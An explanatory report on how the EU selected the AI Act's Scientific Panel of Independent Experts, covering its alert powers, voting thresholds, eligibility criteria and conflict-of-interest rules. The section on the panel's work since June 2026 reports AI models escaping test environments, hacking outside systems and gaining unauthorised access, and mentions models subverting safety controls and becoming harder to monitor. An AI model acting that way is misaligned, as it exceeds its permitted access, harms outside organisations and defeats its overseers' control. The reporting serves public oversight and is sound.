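# How the EU selected the AI Act's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts

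## What the panel does and which rules govern its selection

The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts is a group of 60 specialists who advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, on the most capable artificial intelligence models. Its members can also formally warn the Commission that a particular model may endanger the EU as a whole. The Commission announced the first members on 1 June 2026, almost a year after opening a public call for applications.

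The panel helps enforce the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished applications such as software that ranks job candidates. The panel deals mainly with general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Act imposes duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

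Under the Act, some GPAI models carry "systemic risk", meaning possible harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large that stems from a model's unusual capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model is presumed to carry this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters, the size of its training data or its number of registered users. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

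The AI Office, a part of the Commission created in January 2024, enforces the GPAI rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Companies with inadequate safety precautions can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Inside IT, 2026, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*).

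The AI Office has few staff for this work. Shortly before the new powers began, Stan reported that the unit that would use them had 36 people, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported 40 staff working on AI safety. The panel's 60 outside experts therefore outnumber the Office's safety specialists, although panel members have other jobs and serve part-time. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, counted the panel among Europe's most influential bodies in digital governance. Its influence is indirect, since it cannot fine a company or take a model off the market, but its members can affect which models the AI Office examines and what it asks about them.

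Two other bodies advise on the Act. The AI Board consists of representatives of the Member States. The Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed alongside the panel, draws its members from industry, civil society and academia, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Panel members sit in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone.

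### The tasks

The panel's tasks stand in the third paragraph of the European Union's *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts* (2024). On GPAI models and systems, its members are to:

- alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks at EU level;
- contribute to tools and methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models;
- advise on which GPAI models count as having systemic risk;
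- advise on the classification of GPAI models and systems more generally;
- contribute to other tools and templates.

The remaining tasks extend beyond GPAI. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI products on sale, can ask the panel for help, and the panel can support their work across borders. It also assists the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, in which the Commission resolves the dispute when one country restricts an AI system and another objects. National authorities send their requests to the AI Office, which considers whether the panel has capacity for each one and can refuse it.

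For each of these tasks, the Commission may appoint three of the panel's sixty members, a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors, after consulting the panel's Chair. It considers members' expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. The Commission can also engage individual members to evaluate a company's model on the Commission's behalf. Panel members can therefore have much closer contact with a provider's confidential material than they would in ordinary advisory work.

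### Two powers and the votes they need

The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a GPAI model. The panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

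Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the detailed rules for the panel, requires at least a simple majority of the members to support an alert, or 31 on a panel of 60. Because the majority is of all members rather than of votes cast, an expert who stays away has the same effect as one who votes against. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce the effect of absences, since the Regulation provides for voting by silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline normally count as agreeing.

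Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to process it. It can close the alert without acting, or it can request information from the provider, evaluate the model or request corrective measures, but it must inform the AI Board before taking any of these steps. If it acts, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on the measures. An alert may also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings the heavier duties. The panel can therefore force the AI Office to make a decision but cannot dictate which one, and the Office can delay the two-week period by asking for further information.

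The panel's other main power is to ask the Commission to seek information from a provider, which the panel cannot do directly. Only a rapporteur can make the request, and at least one third of the members, 20 of 60, must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot go ahead without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to assess the request, taking trade secrets into account, and must give reasons if it refuses.

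If the provider hands over material, only the rapporteur and the contributors can see it, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first sign a declaration on how they will use the material and describe how they will protect it. There are usually two contributors, so 57 of the panel's 60 members do not see the material.

An information request needs fewer votes than an alert but depends more on the Commission. Members may start preparing an alert whenever they choose, whereas the Commission appoints rapporteurs. Rapporteurs and contributors are paid for tasks the AI Office requests, but the Regulation has no equivalent provision for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative.

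### Three layers of rules

The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, set the highest-ranking rules in Article 68 of the AI Act. It requires the Commission to set up a panel and select members who have expertise in AI, are independent of AI providers and can work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission must also ensure fair gender and geographical representation, but Article 68 sets no quotas. The Commission also decides the number of seats, in consultation with the AI Board. Article 68 left the details to an implementing act, a type of secondary law that the Commission drafts and a committee of Member State representatives examines before adoption.

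That act is the Implementing Regulation of 7 March 2025, and most of the figures come from it. The panel may have at most 60 experts. The Commission sets the number for each two-year term, after consulting the AI Board, based on the expected workload and the expertise it needs. The Regulation also limits how many experts may be nationals of any one country, sets the gender balance rule and the voting thresholds, and provides for a reserve list of suitable applicants who did not get a seat. The thresholds are fractions, so a smaller panel in a later term would need fewer than 31 votes for an alert.

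The Regulation leaves much of the substance of the selection criteria to the third layer, the call for applications. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) set the number of experts for the first term at 60, the highest the Regulation permits. Article 68 refers to scientific or technical expertise in AI generally, but the call sought people who could support enforcement on GPAI models and systems. The Commission said it chose this narrower focus because the GPAI rules were about to apply. The panel still has duties towards national authorities, whose work mostly concerns other kinds of AI product.

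The Act takes precedence over the Regulation, which takes precedence over the call. Within those limits the Commission had wide discretion, since it drafted both the Regulation and the call and then chose the members. Member States examined the draft Regulation in committee and gave their view on the panel's size through the AI Board. None of the three texts gives Member States a vote on individual appointments.

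### From draft rules to enforcement

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | The Commission publishes draft rules for the panel |
| 15 November 2024 | The period for public feedback on the draft ends |
| 7 March 2025 | The Commission adopts the Implementing Regulation |
| 16 June 2025 | The Commission opens the call for experts |
| 14 September 2025 | Deadline for applications |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission announces the 60 appointments |
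| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over GPAI providers begin |

The European Commission announced the call in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and gave applicants about three months to respond. It then took eight and a half months to announce the result.

That interval mattered because providers' duties for GPAI models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not compel providers to answer questions or open their models until August 2026. The Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the intervening year, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But there was no panel to issue alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

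### The panel's work since June 2026

The new members soon had a serious case to consider. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Specialists call such incidents loss of control, because the model acts outside the limits its developers meant to impose.

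The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Inside IT reported that more than 30 companies received requests, and the questions covered copyright as well as safety.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. According to the Commission's page about the panel, the subjects were the loss-of-control incidents, how far humans can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen told the experts that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026)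 reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel had discussed that subject on 9 October, but the Commission did not identify which questions came from the panel.

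This is the clearest evidence so far that a seat on the panel brings practical influence. It also shows the experts working more by cooperating with the AI Office than by using their formal powers. In its account of the panel's work up to late November, the Commission mentioned neither a qualified alert nor a request for information backed by a third of the members.

The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, in Brussels on 23 November, with some members joining online. By then the members had nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as Chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as Vice-Chair, and both had met the Advisory Forum the week before. In the morning, the AI Office briefed the experts on its first enforcement actions and invited them to propose topics. In the afternoon, the meeting turned to planning the panel's initial work on evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation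 and other socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

The requests the panel contributed to may now lead to formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could start that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research activities and both breaches happened during testing.

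## Who could apply and what the application had to contain

The Commission invited individuals, not organisations, to apply. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a professor on the panel does not represent her university and cannot send a colleague in her place. Applicants did not need EU citizenship, but at least four-fifths of the seats must go to nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

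### Three tests

The European Commission set three kinds of criteria in its call. To be admissible, an application had to be complete and on time. To be eligible, applicants had to meet requirements on qualifications and independence. The selection criteria covered the knowledge and personal qualities needed for the panel's work.

| Test | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| Admissibility | A file sent by the deadline, with a statement of motivation, a CV and a declaration of interests |
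| Eligibility | A doctorate in a relevant field, or experience that matches one; a professional record with demonstrable scientific impact; independence from AI providers |
| Selection criteria | Expertise in at least one of eight areas; independence from AI providers; impartiality and objectivity; an ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively |

These tests overlap in the call. It lists the eligibility conditions under the heading "Selection criteria", and independence is both an eligibility condition and a selection criterion. Applicants also had to submit a declaration of interests, disclosing ties that could affect their judgement. Without it, the application was inadmissible and the applicant ineligible.

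The Commission introduced the doctorate condition in the call. Neither the AI Act nor the Implementing Regulation mentions a doctorate, so the Commission could change the condition for the next term without amending either law. It did not list which PhD disciplines were relevant. Applicants could show scientific impact in AI research or in the study of AI's effects, so an economist or a sociologist could qualify without having built a model.

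### The eight areas of expertise

Applicants had to substantiate their expertise in at least one of these areas:

- model evaluation: measuring what GPAI models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have, for instance through benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task;
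- risk assessment: methods for identifying, estimating and judging risks, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use;
- technical mitigations: filters, watermarks, additional training for safety and other safeguards, together with the company policies that govern them;
- misuse and deployment risks: harm from the way people use models, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, mass manipulation, or discrimination;
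- cyber offence: the use of models to find and exploit software flaws, deceive people into giving access, or attack critical infrastructure;
- provider security: protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, from leaks, theft or removal by the model itself;
- emergent risks: dangers that arise from a model's own tendencies and abilities, such as deception, self-replication or recursive self-improvement;
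- compute measurement: measuring, reporting and verifying the computation used in training, on which the Act's 10^25 threshold depends.

Applicants needed expertise in only one area, and the Commission did not say how many of the sixty seats it wanted to fill from each. Every entry in the call ends with "etc.", so the examples are not exhaustive. Some subjects appear twice, such as loss of control, which is listed under both misuse and emergent risks.

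Thirteen months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, the Commission was already looking for people who understood autonomous cyber operations and containment failures.

### General-purpose AI or wider expertise

The call covers a narrower range of expertise than the Implementing Regulation. In Article 3 of the regulation, the European Commission included expertise in fundamental rights, equality and applied sectors (fields in which people use AI, such as medicine or finance) "as appropriate". The corresponding sentence in the call omits all three. Two of the call's eight areas, model evaluation and misuse, include fundamental rights, and the misuse area also covers discrimination and fairness. None of the eight areas is specifically for applied sectors.

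This omission does not override the Regulation, and the words "as appropriate" let the Commission decide how much of this expertise it needs. But the omission may have affected who applied. For a specialist in hospital or recruitment software, risk assessment would have been the most obvious area to apply under, because it expressly covers AI beyond GPAI models. National authorities may ask the panel for help with such products.

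Several organisations had raised the issue in comments on the draft Regulation in November 2024. On actuary.eu, the Actuarial Association of Europe said the draft focused too much on GPAI, given the panel's other tasks. It supported the reference to applied sectors and rights, although Article 68 contains no such reference. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties welcomed the inclusion of rights and equality in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). ACT | The App Association's *Response to the EC consultation on the AI scientific panel* (2024) called for experts who understand the constraints on small businesses, which are not listed in any of the eight areas.

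In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the Europe Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international professional society, asked the Commission to describe the panel's work in more detail before limiting the number of experts. It argued that the right number depends on how many sub-areas the panel covers and what kind of work it does. It also wanted the Commission to look beyond technical and scientific skills, to fields such as ethics, law, socio-economic impacts and the behavioural sciences.

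The Commission largely set aside the request about the number of experts. Under Article 68 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the size of the panel must match "the required needs". But the Regulation set the ceiling of 60 before any panel had done any work, and the call used that maximum without giving a workload estimate. The call named the sub-areas, but in the same document as the number. According to the European Commission, members were still "scoping" their initial work at their meeting in November 2026. The Regulation provides for the Commission to evaluate the ceiling in the light of experience, so the number for a later term may rest on better evidence.

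On expertise, the eight areas meet the committee's request in part:

| Field the committee named | Where it fits in the call |
|---|---|
| Socio-economic impacts | Named directly, as economic impact analysis under model evaluation |
| Law | Indirectly, through assessments of fundamental rights and risks to them |
| Behavioural sciences | Indirectly, through harmful manipulation and social engineering |
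| Ethics | Not named; discrimination and fairness come closest |

The Commission sorted the areas by problem rather than by academic discipline. A lawyer or psychologist could therefore apply, but had to connect their work to one of the listed problems. The final Regulation had also moved towards the committee's position by adding "sociotechnical" expertise and the impacts of AI to the draft's "scientific or technical" expertise.

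The call did not guarantee that the Commission would choose anyone from these fields. In its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, had proposed that the Regulation list both technical and social fields and require proportionate representation across them. The Commission put a list in the call but set no proportions.

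Zenner wanted more specialisation. He thought earlier European expert groups had consisted only of AI generalists, with mixed results, and that the new panel needed people who had tested advanced models from outside the companies that build them. For a first term, the Commission's choice is easier to defend by the need for specialists than as a reading of its own Regulation. The panel's strongest powers concern GPAI models, and a general knowledge of AI would be of limited use in judging whether one of them is dangerous. The drawback is that national authorities may find few specialists in their sectors on the panel.

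### The application file

Applicants had to submit their files through the Commission's online survey tool by 18:00 CET on Sunday 14 September 2025. Taken literally, that was 19:00 in Brussels, which was on summer time, but a cautious applicant would have kept to 18:00 local time. The file consisted of:

- a statement of motivation of at most two pages, which also had to explain what the applicant could contribute;
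- a CV, preferably of no more than four pages;
- a declaration of interests on the standard form;
- optionally, supporting documents, such as a statement from a public authority attesting to the applicant's scientific expertise.

The call required no references or samples of work, although the Commission could ask for publications and other documents later. The AI Office also collected each applicant's sex and nationality, which it needed to apply the rules on balance.

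A statement from an authority could help someone whose work leaves little public record, such as a specialist at a national cybersecurity agency. The call mentions only authorities in the EU and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, so applicants from elsewhere may have had no equivalent. The Regulation allows these statements to cover scientific, technical and sociotechnical expertise, but the call mentions only scientific expertise. Zenner urged the Commission not to trust Member States' recommendations blindly.

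Applicants could write in any official EU language. The Commission noted that applications in English would be easier to evaluate and suggested including an English summary with those in other languages. There was no language test, but the panel generally meets and drafts documents in English, so a member without good English would struggle to take part.

### Term, workload and pay

Members serve 24-month terms, which the Commission can renew. The Regulation sets no limit on renewals for ordinary members, but the Chair and Vice-Chair can have their terms renewed only once. Members must be willing to attend meetings systematically, help prepare them and comment on documents. The call gave no estimate of the hours or the number of meetings a year, which made it hard for applicants to judge whether they could combine the role with a job.

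The Commission pays only rapporteurs and contributors on tasks the AI Office requests, so experts are not paid for ordinary meetings or for commenting on documents. The call gives no rate of pay and refers instead to the Commission's existing rules. Within the available budget, the Commission reimburses travel expenses and, where the panel's secretariat considers it appropriate, subsistence.

These terms suit people whose employer lets them do advisory work while paying their regular salary. A self-employed consultant loses income with every unpaid day and cannot make up the loss with a contract from an AI provider. Most of the appointed experts work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and the others in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The pay rules may have contributed to this mix, but the independence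 requirement alone would have kept out the staff of AI companies.

### An applicant without a PhD

An invented applicant can show how the tests work. Ana is a 29-year-old Portuguese security researcher with a master's degree in computer science. She has spent six years looking for weaknesses in software, the last three at a non-profit institute that tests language models. She has published two conference papers and a free set of tests that other researchers use, but most of her findings are in confidential reports. Two years ago she did a short paid job for an AI company.

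Ana's file is admissible if it arrives on time with the three required documents. A five-page CV should not hurt her application, because four pages is only the preferred length. A three-page statement of motivation would exceed the two-page maximum, and the call does not specify whether the Commission would reject the file or stop reading after the second page. The declaration of interests is a greater risk, because if she answers "yes" to the question about past work without giving details, the form counts as incomplete and the Commission must reject her application.

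To be eligible, Ana needs experience "equivalent" to a PhD, but the call does not define "equivalent". It could mean several years of research, a body of published work comparable to a thesis, or seniority in a technical profession. Her six years of practice fit some of these readings better than others. A strict reading would also exclude some of the experts Zenner hoped to see on the panel, those in their twenties and thirties who work directly on advanced AI.

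Even if the Commission accepts her experience in place of a doctorate, Ana must also prove her scientific impact, as applicants with a PhD must. The call does not define "proven scientific impact" either. It sets no minimum number of publications or citations and does not specify whether a widely used testing tool counts as much as a journal article. Ana can point to her papers and tests, but she may not be able to share the confidential reports. A statement from Portugal's cybersecurity authority might partly make up for their absence. Her job for the AI company ended before she applied, so it does not make her ineligible, but she must declare it.

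Under the selection criteria, Ana can rely on either model evaluation or cyber offence. Her diligence and impartiality are harder to document, because she has little evidence to offer beyond her CV, her declaration and two pages of motivation. Even if she met every criterion, the Commission could prefer other candidates, in which case it would put her on the reserve list. She could then join the panel if a member left during the two-year term.

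## Independence from AI providers and the declaration of interests

Article 68 of the AI Act requires every panel member to be independent of "any provider" of AI systems or GPAI models, but it does not define independence. The Commission therefore had to write a test that officials could apply to applications. It wrote three versions between October 2024 and June 2025, and they differ on which ties disqualify an expert.

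### Three versions of the rule

The European Commission's *Draft implementing regulation* (2024) had the strictest wording. In its comments that November, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) quoted the two relevant provisions, one prohibiting "financial or other interests" in a provider and the other making "absence of conflict of interest" a selection criterion. Read literally, these provisions would have disqualified an applicant who owned a single share in Microsoft.

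The final Regulation contains neither phrase. Under Article 10(2), the European Commission requires a member to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider" during the term of office. The sentence ends with "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The call omits those words and applies the rule from the day of the application.

| Text | Ties that disqualify | Period |
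|---|---|---|
| Draft, October 2024 | Any financial or other interest in a provider; any conflict of interest | Present ties |
| Implementing Regulation, March 2025 | Employment by a provider or a contract with one, "which could affect" independence | The two-year term |
| Call, June 2025 | Employment by a provider or a contract with one | The date of application and the two-year term |

Bertuzzi's *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (2025) lists conflict of interest among the sensitive matters on which the final act differed significantly from the draft. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the Commission narrowed the conflict-of-interest condition, so work for think tanks or rights holders does not expressly count against an expert. The recitals, which give the reasons for the Regulation, do not explain the change.

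ICCL had pointed out an inconsistency in the draft, which required experts to have no conflicts but also said in a recital that "possible conflicts" had to be considered when assigning tasks. ICCL wanted the Commission to amend the recital and disqualify anyone who declared a conflict. Instead, the Commission deleted the requirement that experts have no conflicts and kept the task-by-task weighing of conflicts, which is now in Article 7.

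The words "which could affect" may explain why the Commission prohibits these ties, in which case the prohibition covers every contract, or they may limit it to contracts that could influence an expert's judgement. The comma before "which" suggests the first reading, but the second is more practical, because the first would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT and so has a contract with OpenAI. The call omits these words, so read literally it would bar such a subscriber from applying. The Commission can hardly have meant that, and it probably read the call in the light of the Regulation.

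The call's independence rule applies on the day of the application and during the term of office, but not in the months between the deadline and the appointments. An applicant who took a short contract with a provider that winter and finished it by spring would not have broken the rule as written, but would have had to declare the contract before appointment.

### Who counts as a provider

Article 3 of the Act defines "provider" much more widely than AI companies such as OpenAI, Google or Mistral. The definition covers AI systems as well as GPAI models, and public authorities as well as companies, whether or not they charge for the system or model. It also includes bodies that put a system into service for their own use. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring software can be a provider, and so can a hospital or a ministry.

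A university that builds a chatbot to advise its students may also be a provider, which would make its professors employees of a provider. The Act's exemption for scientific research would not obviously cover a tool in everyday use. Yet most panel members work in academia, so the Commission is unlikely to have applied the definition literally to every university. The qualifier in Article 10(2) provides a way to avoid this result, since a university's chatbot is unlikely to affect a job in its philosophy department. The call gives applicants no guidance on this.

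### The eight headings of the declaration

The declaration of interests covers far more than the ties that disqualify an expert. In Annex I to the call, the European Commission set out eight headings:

| Heading | What applicants must declare | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment, consultancy and legal representation | Jobs, advisory work and other professional relationships, including unpaid posts | Past five years |
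| 2. Managing and scientific advisory bodies | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on a scientific advisory body | Past five years |
| 3. Research support | Grants, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary support, to the applicant or the applicant's research institution | Past five years |
| 4. Financial interests | Investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or carrying 5% or more of its votes | Current |
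| 5. Intellectual property | Patents, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current |
| 6. Public statements and positions | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process; posts in which the applicant represented interests or defended an opinion in the field | Past five years for opinions and testimony; no limit given for posts |
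| 7. Close family | Relatives' interests that could appear to undermine the applicant's independence | No limit given |
| 8. Other information | Anything else that could appear to undermine independence | No limit given |

The first three headings apply to any organisation "with an interest in the field", including governments and non-profits. A professor with a grant from a national research council that funds AI work would therefore have to answer "yes" under the third heading, as would a colleague who received nothing personally but whose institute did. Few people qualified for the panel could truthfully answer "no" throughout.

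Some interests fall outside the specific headings. The €10,000 threshold applies to each company separately, so someone with €9,000 in each of five AI companies has nothing to declare under the fourth heading. Close family includes spouses, registered partners, parents and children (including a spouse's children), but not siblings or unregistered partners. The eighth heading could cover these interests, but applicants must judge what others might find troubling.

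### From declaration to decision

A declared interest is not automatically a conflict of interest. In Annex II to the call, the Commission told applicants that answering "yes" to a question about their interests would not by itself disqualify them or limit their participation. Commission officials review the answers, and the AI Office can check them against public sources such as publications. The officials must decide whether an interest compromises the person's capacity to act independently and in the public interest, or whether others could reasonably think it does.

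If the officials find no conflict of interest, the applicant remains eligible. If they find one, they can appoint the applicant with restrictions or refuse the appointment, in which case they must inform the applicant of the assessment's result. A restricted member may have to miss certain meetings, take no part in drafting an opinion, or abstain from discussing or voting on particular items. Annex II does not mention asking applicants to sell shares or give up a post, although nothing prevents them from doing so unprompted.

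Restrictions also make a qualified alert harder to pass, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against it. If ten members could not vote because they had ties to the company concerned, the alert would still need 31 votes from the remaining 50.

The assessment continues after appointment. Experts must update their declarations before they join the panel or the reserve list, and again whenever their circumstances change, including when they plan new activities. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, identifies and manages conflicts during the term. When the Commission engages a member to evaluate a company's model, it must also check whether that work could affect the member's existing panel tasks. Members who break the independence rules may be dismissed.

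The Commission publishes the declarations of appointed members while they serve, and takes technical steps to keep the forms out of search results. Applicants who declare a relative's interests must tell the relative that the information may become public. The Regulation does not require the Commission to publish its own assessment of a declaration or any restrictions it imposes. The public can therefore know that a member holds shares in a company but not whether the member may vote on that company's models.

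### Shares, an old grant and a job at an evaluator

Suppose an applicant owns €15,000 of shares in a provider. The draft would have excluded her. Under the final rule she can apply, because she is neither an employee nor, in the ordinary sense, a contractor. She must declare the shares, however, because they exceed €10,000, and the Commission could refuse her or keep her away from work on that company. If she sells the shares before applying, the fourth heading, which covers only current investments, no longer applies. If her husband owns them, she must consider the seventh heading, which has no minimum amount.

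A second applicant's research grant from an AI company ended three years ago. He must declare it because it falls within the five-year period, but it does not disqualify him. The likely questions are how large the grant was, whether he hopes for another, and whether any part of the agreement still binds him. If the company can still review his publications, he may have a continuing contract with a provider, in which case the prohibition could apply. If the grant had ended six years ago, he would not have had to list it under research support.

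The hardest case is an applicant who works for an evaluator, an organisation that tests AI companies' models under agreements with those companies. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act negotiations, thought the panel needed such people. The European Commission's list of members gives nationalities but not employers, and refers readers to a separate PDF for biographies and declarations. Other documents connect at least two members, Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix, with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The site that hosts Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) names Hobbhahn as chief executive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Stix under Apollo.

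In November 2026, five and a half months after the Commission announced the panel, Apollo agreed to place six staff inside OpenAI for four months. They are to examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls during training, testing and internal use. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on methods to prevent this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other partners: METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

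These agreements do not put an evaluator's employees in breach of the panel's rule, because Article 10(2) concerns the expert's own employment and contracts, and OpenAI's contract is with Apollo. A member who personally signed a confidentiality agreement with a provider would have a contractual relationship with it, and the Commission would have to decide whether that "could affect" the member's independence. If an evaluator put its own AI system on the market, it would be a provider, and its staff could not serve on the panel.

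The form still applies to the employer's ties. A job at an evaluator belongs under the first heading. The third heading includes non-monetary support to an applicant's research institution, so it may cover help such as the access OpenAI gave METR (2026) to the unedited reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation of that model. A major new agreement with a provider during the term could also require a member to update the declaration, as could a change in the evaluator's legal form. Apollo Research announced in January 2026, between the application deadline and the appointments, that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anyone with more than €10,000 of shares in such a company would have to declare them.

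AI companies define independence differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's, requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. That standard permits a contract but not a shareholding. The Commission's rule for panel members is almost the reverse, because a personal contract disqualifies an expert while a shareholding only has to be declared.

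Confidentiality may cause more practical difficulty than money. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted it. A panel member employed by an evaluator might therefore be unable to tell the other members something important about a model. The panel's work is also confidential, so a member who worked on its questions for OpenAI and Anthropic could not discuss them with a colleague stationed at either company.

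The Commission could deal with this by excluding evaluators' staff from tasks that concern their employers' partners. But OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies the panel most needs to understand, and evaluators' staff are the members most likely to have tested their models. Some evaluators have their own safeguards, such as the policy Apollo published in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). OpenAI's protocols for the new assessments include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

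### Whether conflicts can be managed

ICCL objected to this approach before the Commission had published its draft. In its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." They suggested that if too few experts were free of conflicts, the Commission could consider those with conflicts for the Advisory Forum.

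The letter is less convincing on how many suitable experts there are. Shrishak and Ryan expected the Commission to find an excellent and impartial panel easily, because it and the Member States fund the best academics. But they also quoted Jonathan Kanter, then the senior US antitrust official, who considered truly neutral academic experts increasingly rare. Public funding also does not guarantee independence, since a laboratory can take company money at the same time.

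Zenner reached the opposite conclusion a year later. He accepted that the Commission had to consider conflicts carefully, but observed that the best people in AI often have industry ties through research grants, policy work or red-teaming contracts. He saw no problem as long as a decent number of members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. The final rule is stricter in one respect, because it bars any expert with a current red-teaming contract from a provider, even if the other 59 members are independent.

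ICCL also warned that providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not impartial, citing the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024). In that case, a French company had applied to sell Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) consulted a group of experts and advised against approval, and the Commission refused approval in July 2020. One of the experts was leading the European trial of another company's drug for alcohol dependence at the time, and a second did consultancy work for pharmaceutical companies.

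A lower court had dismissed the company's case, partly because the experts gave their opinion collectively and there was no evidence that either man had been biased. The Court of Justice rejected both reasons. An EU body must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias, so the company did not have to prove that an expert had acted unfairly. One member's conflict of interest is enough to invalidate the procedure, even if the group decides collectively and that member does not lead it, because he can influence the discussion.

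The Court annulled the refusal and also found that the agency should have consulted its standing group on psychiatry, according to the Court's press release *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024). The ruling led the agency to annul an advisory group's advice on an Alzheimer's drug within eight days, which delayed the decision on that drug, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024).

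The judgment supports ICCL's warning about litigation and weakens Zenner's argument about the group, because a member's conflict in a particular case remains a legal problem even if their colleagues have none. But the Court did not require the elimination of every conflict. It accepted that the need for the best scientific advice can justify relaxing restrictions somewhat, provided they are proportionate to the interest at stake. An agency still may not adopt weak restrictions "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

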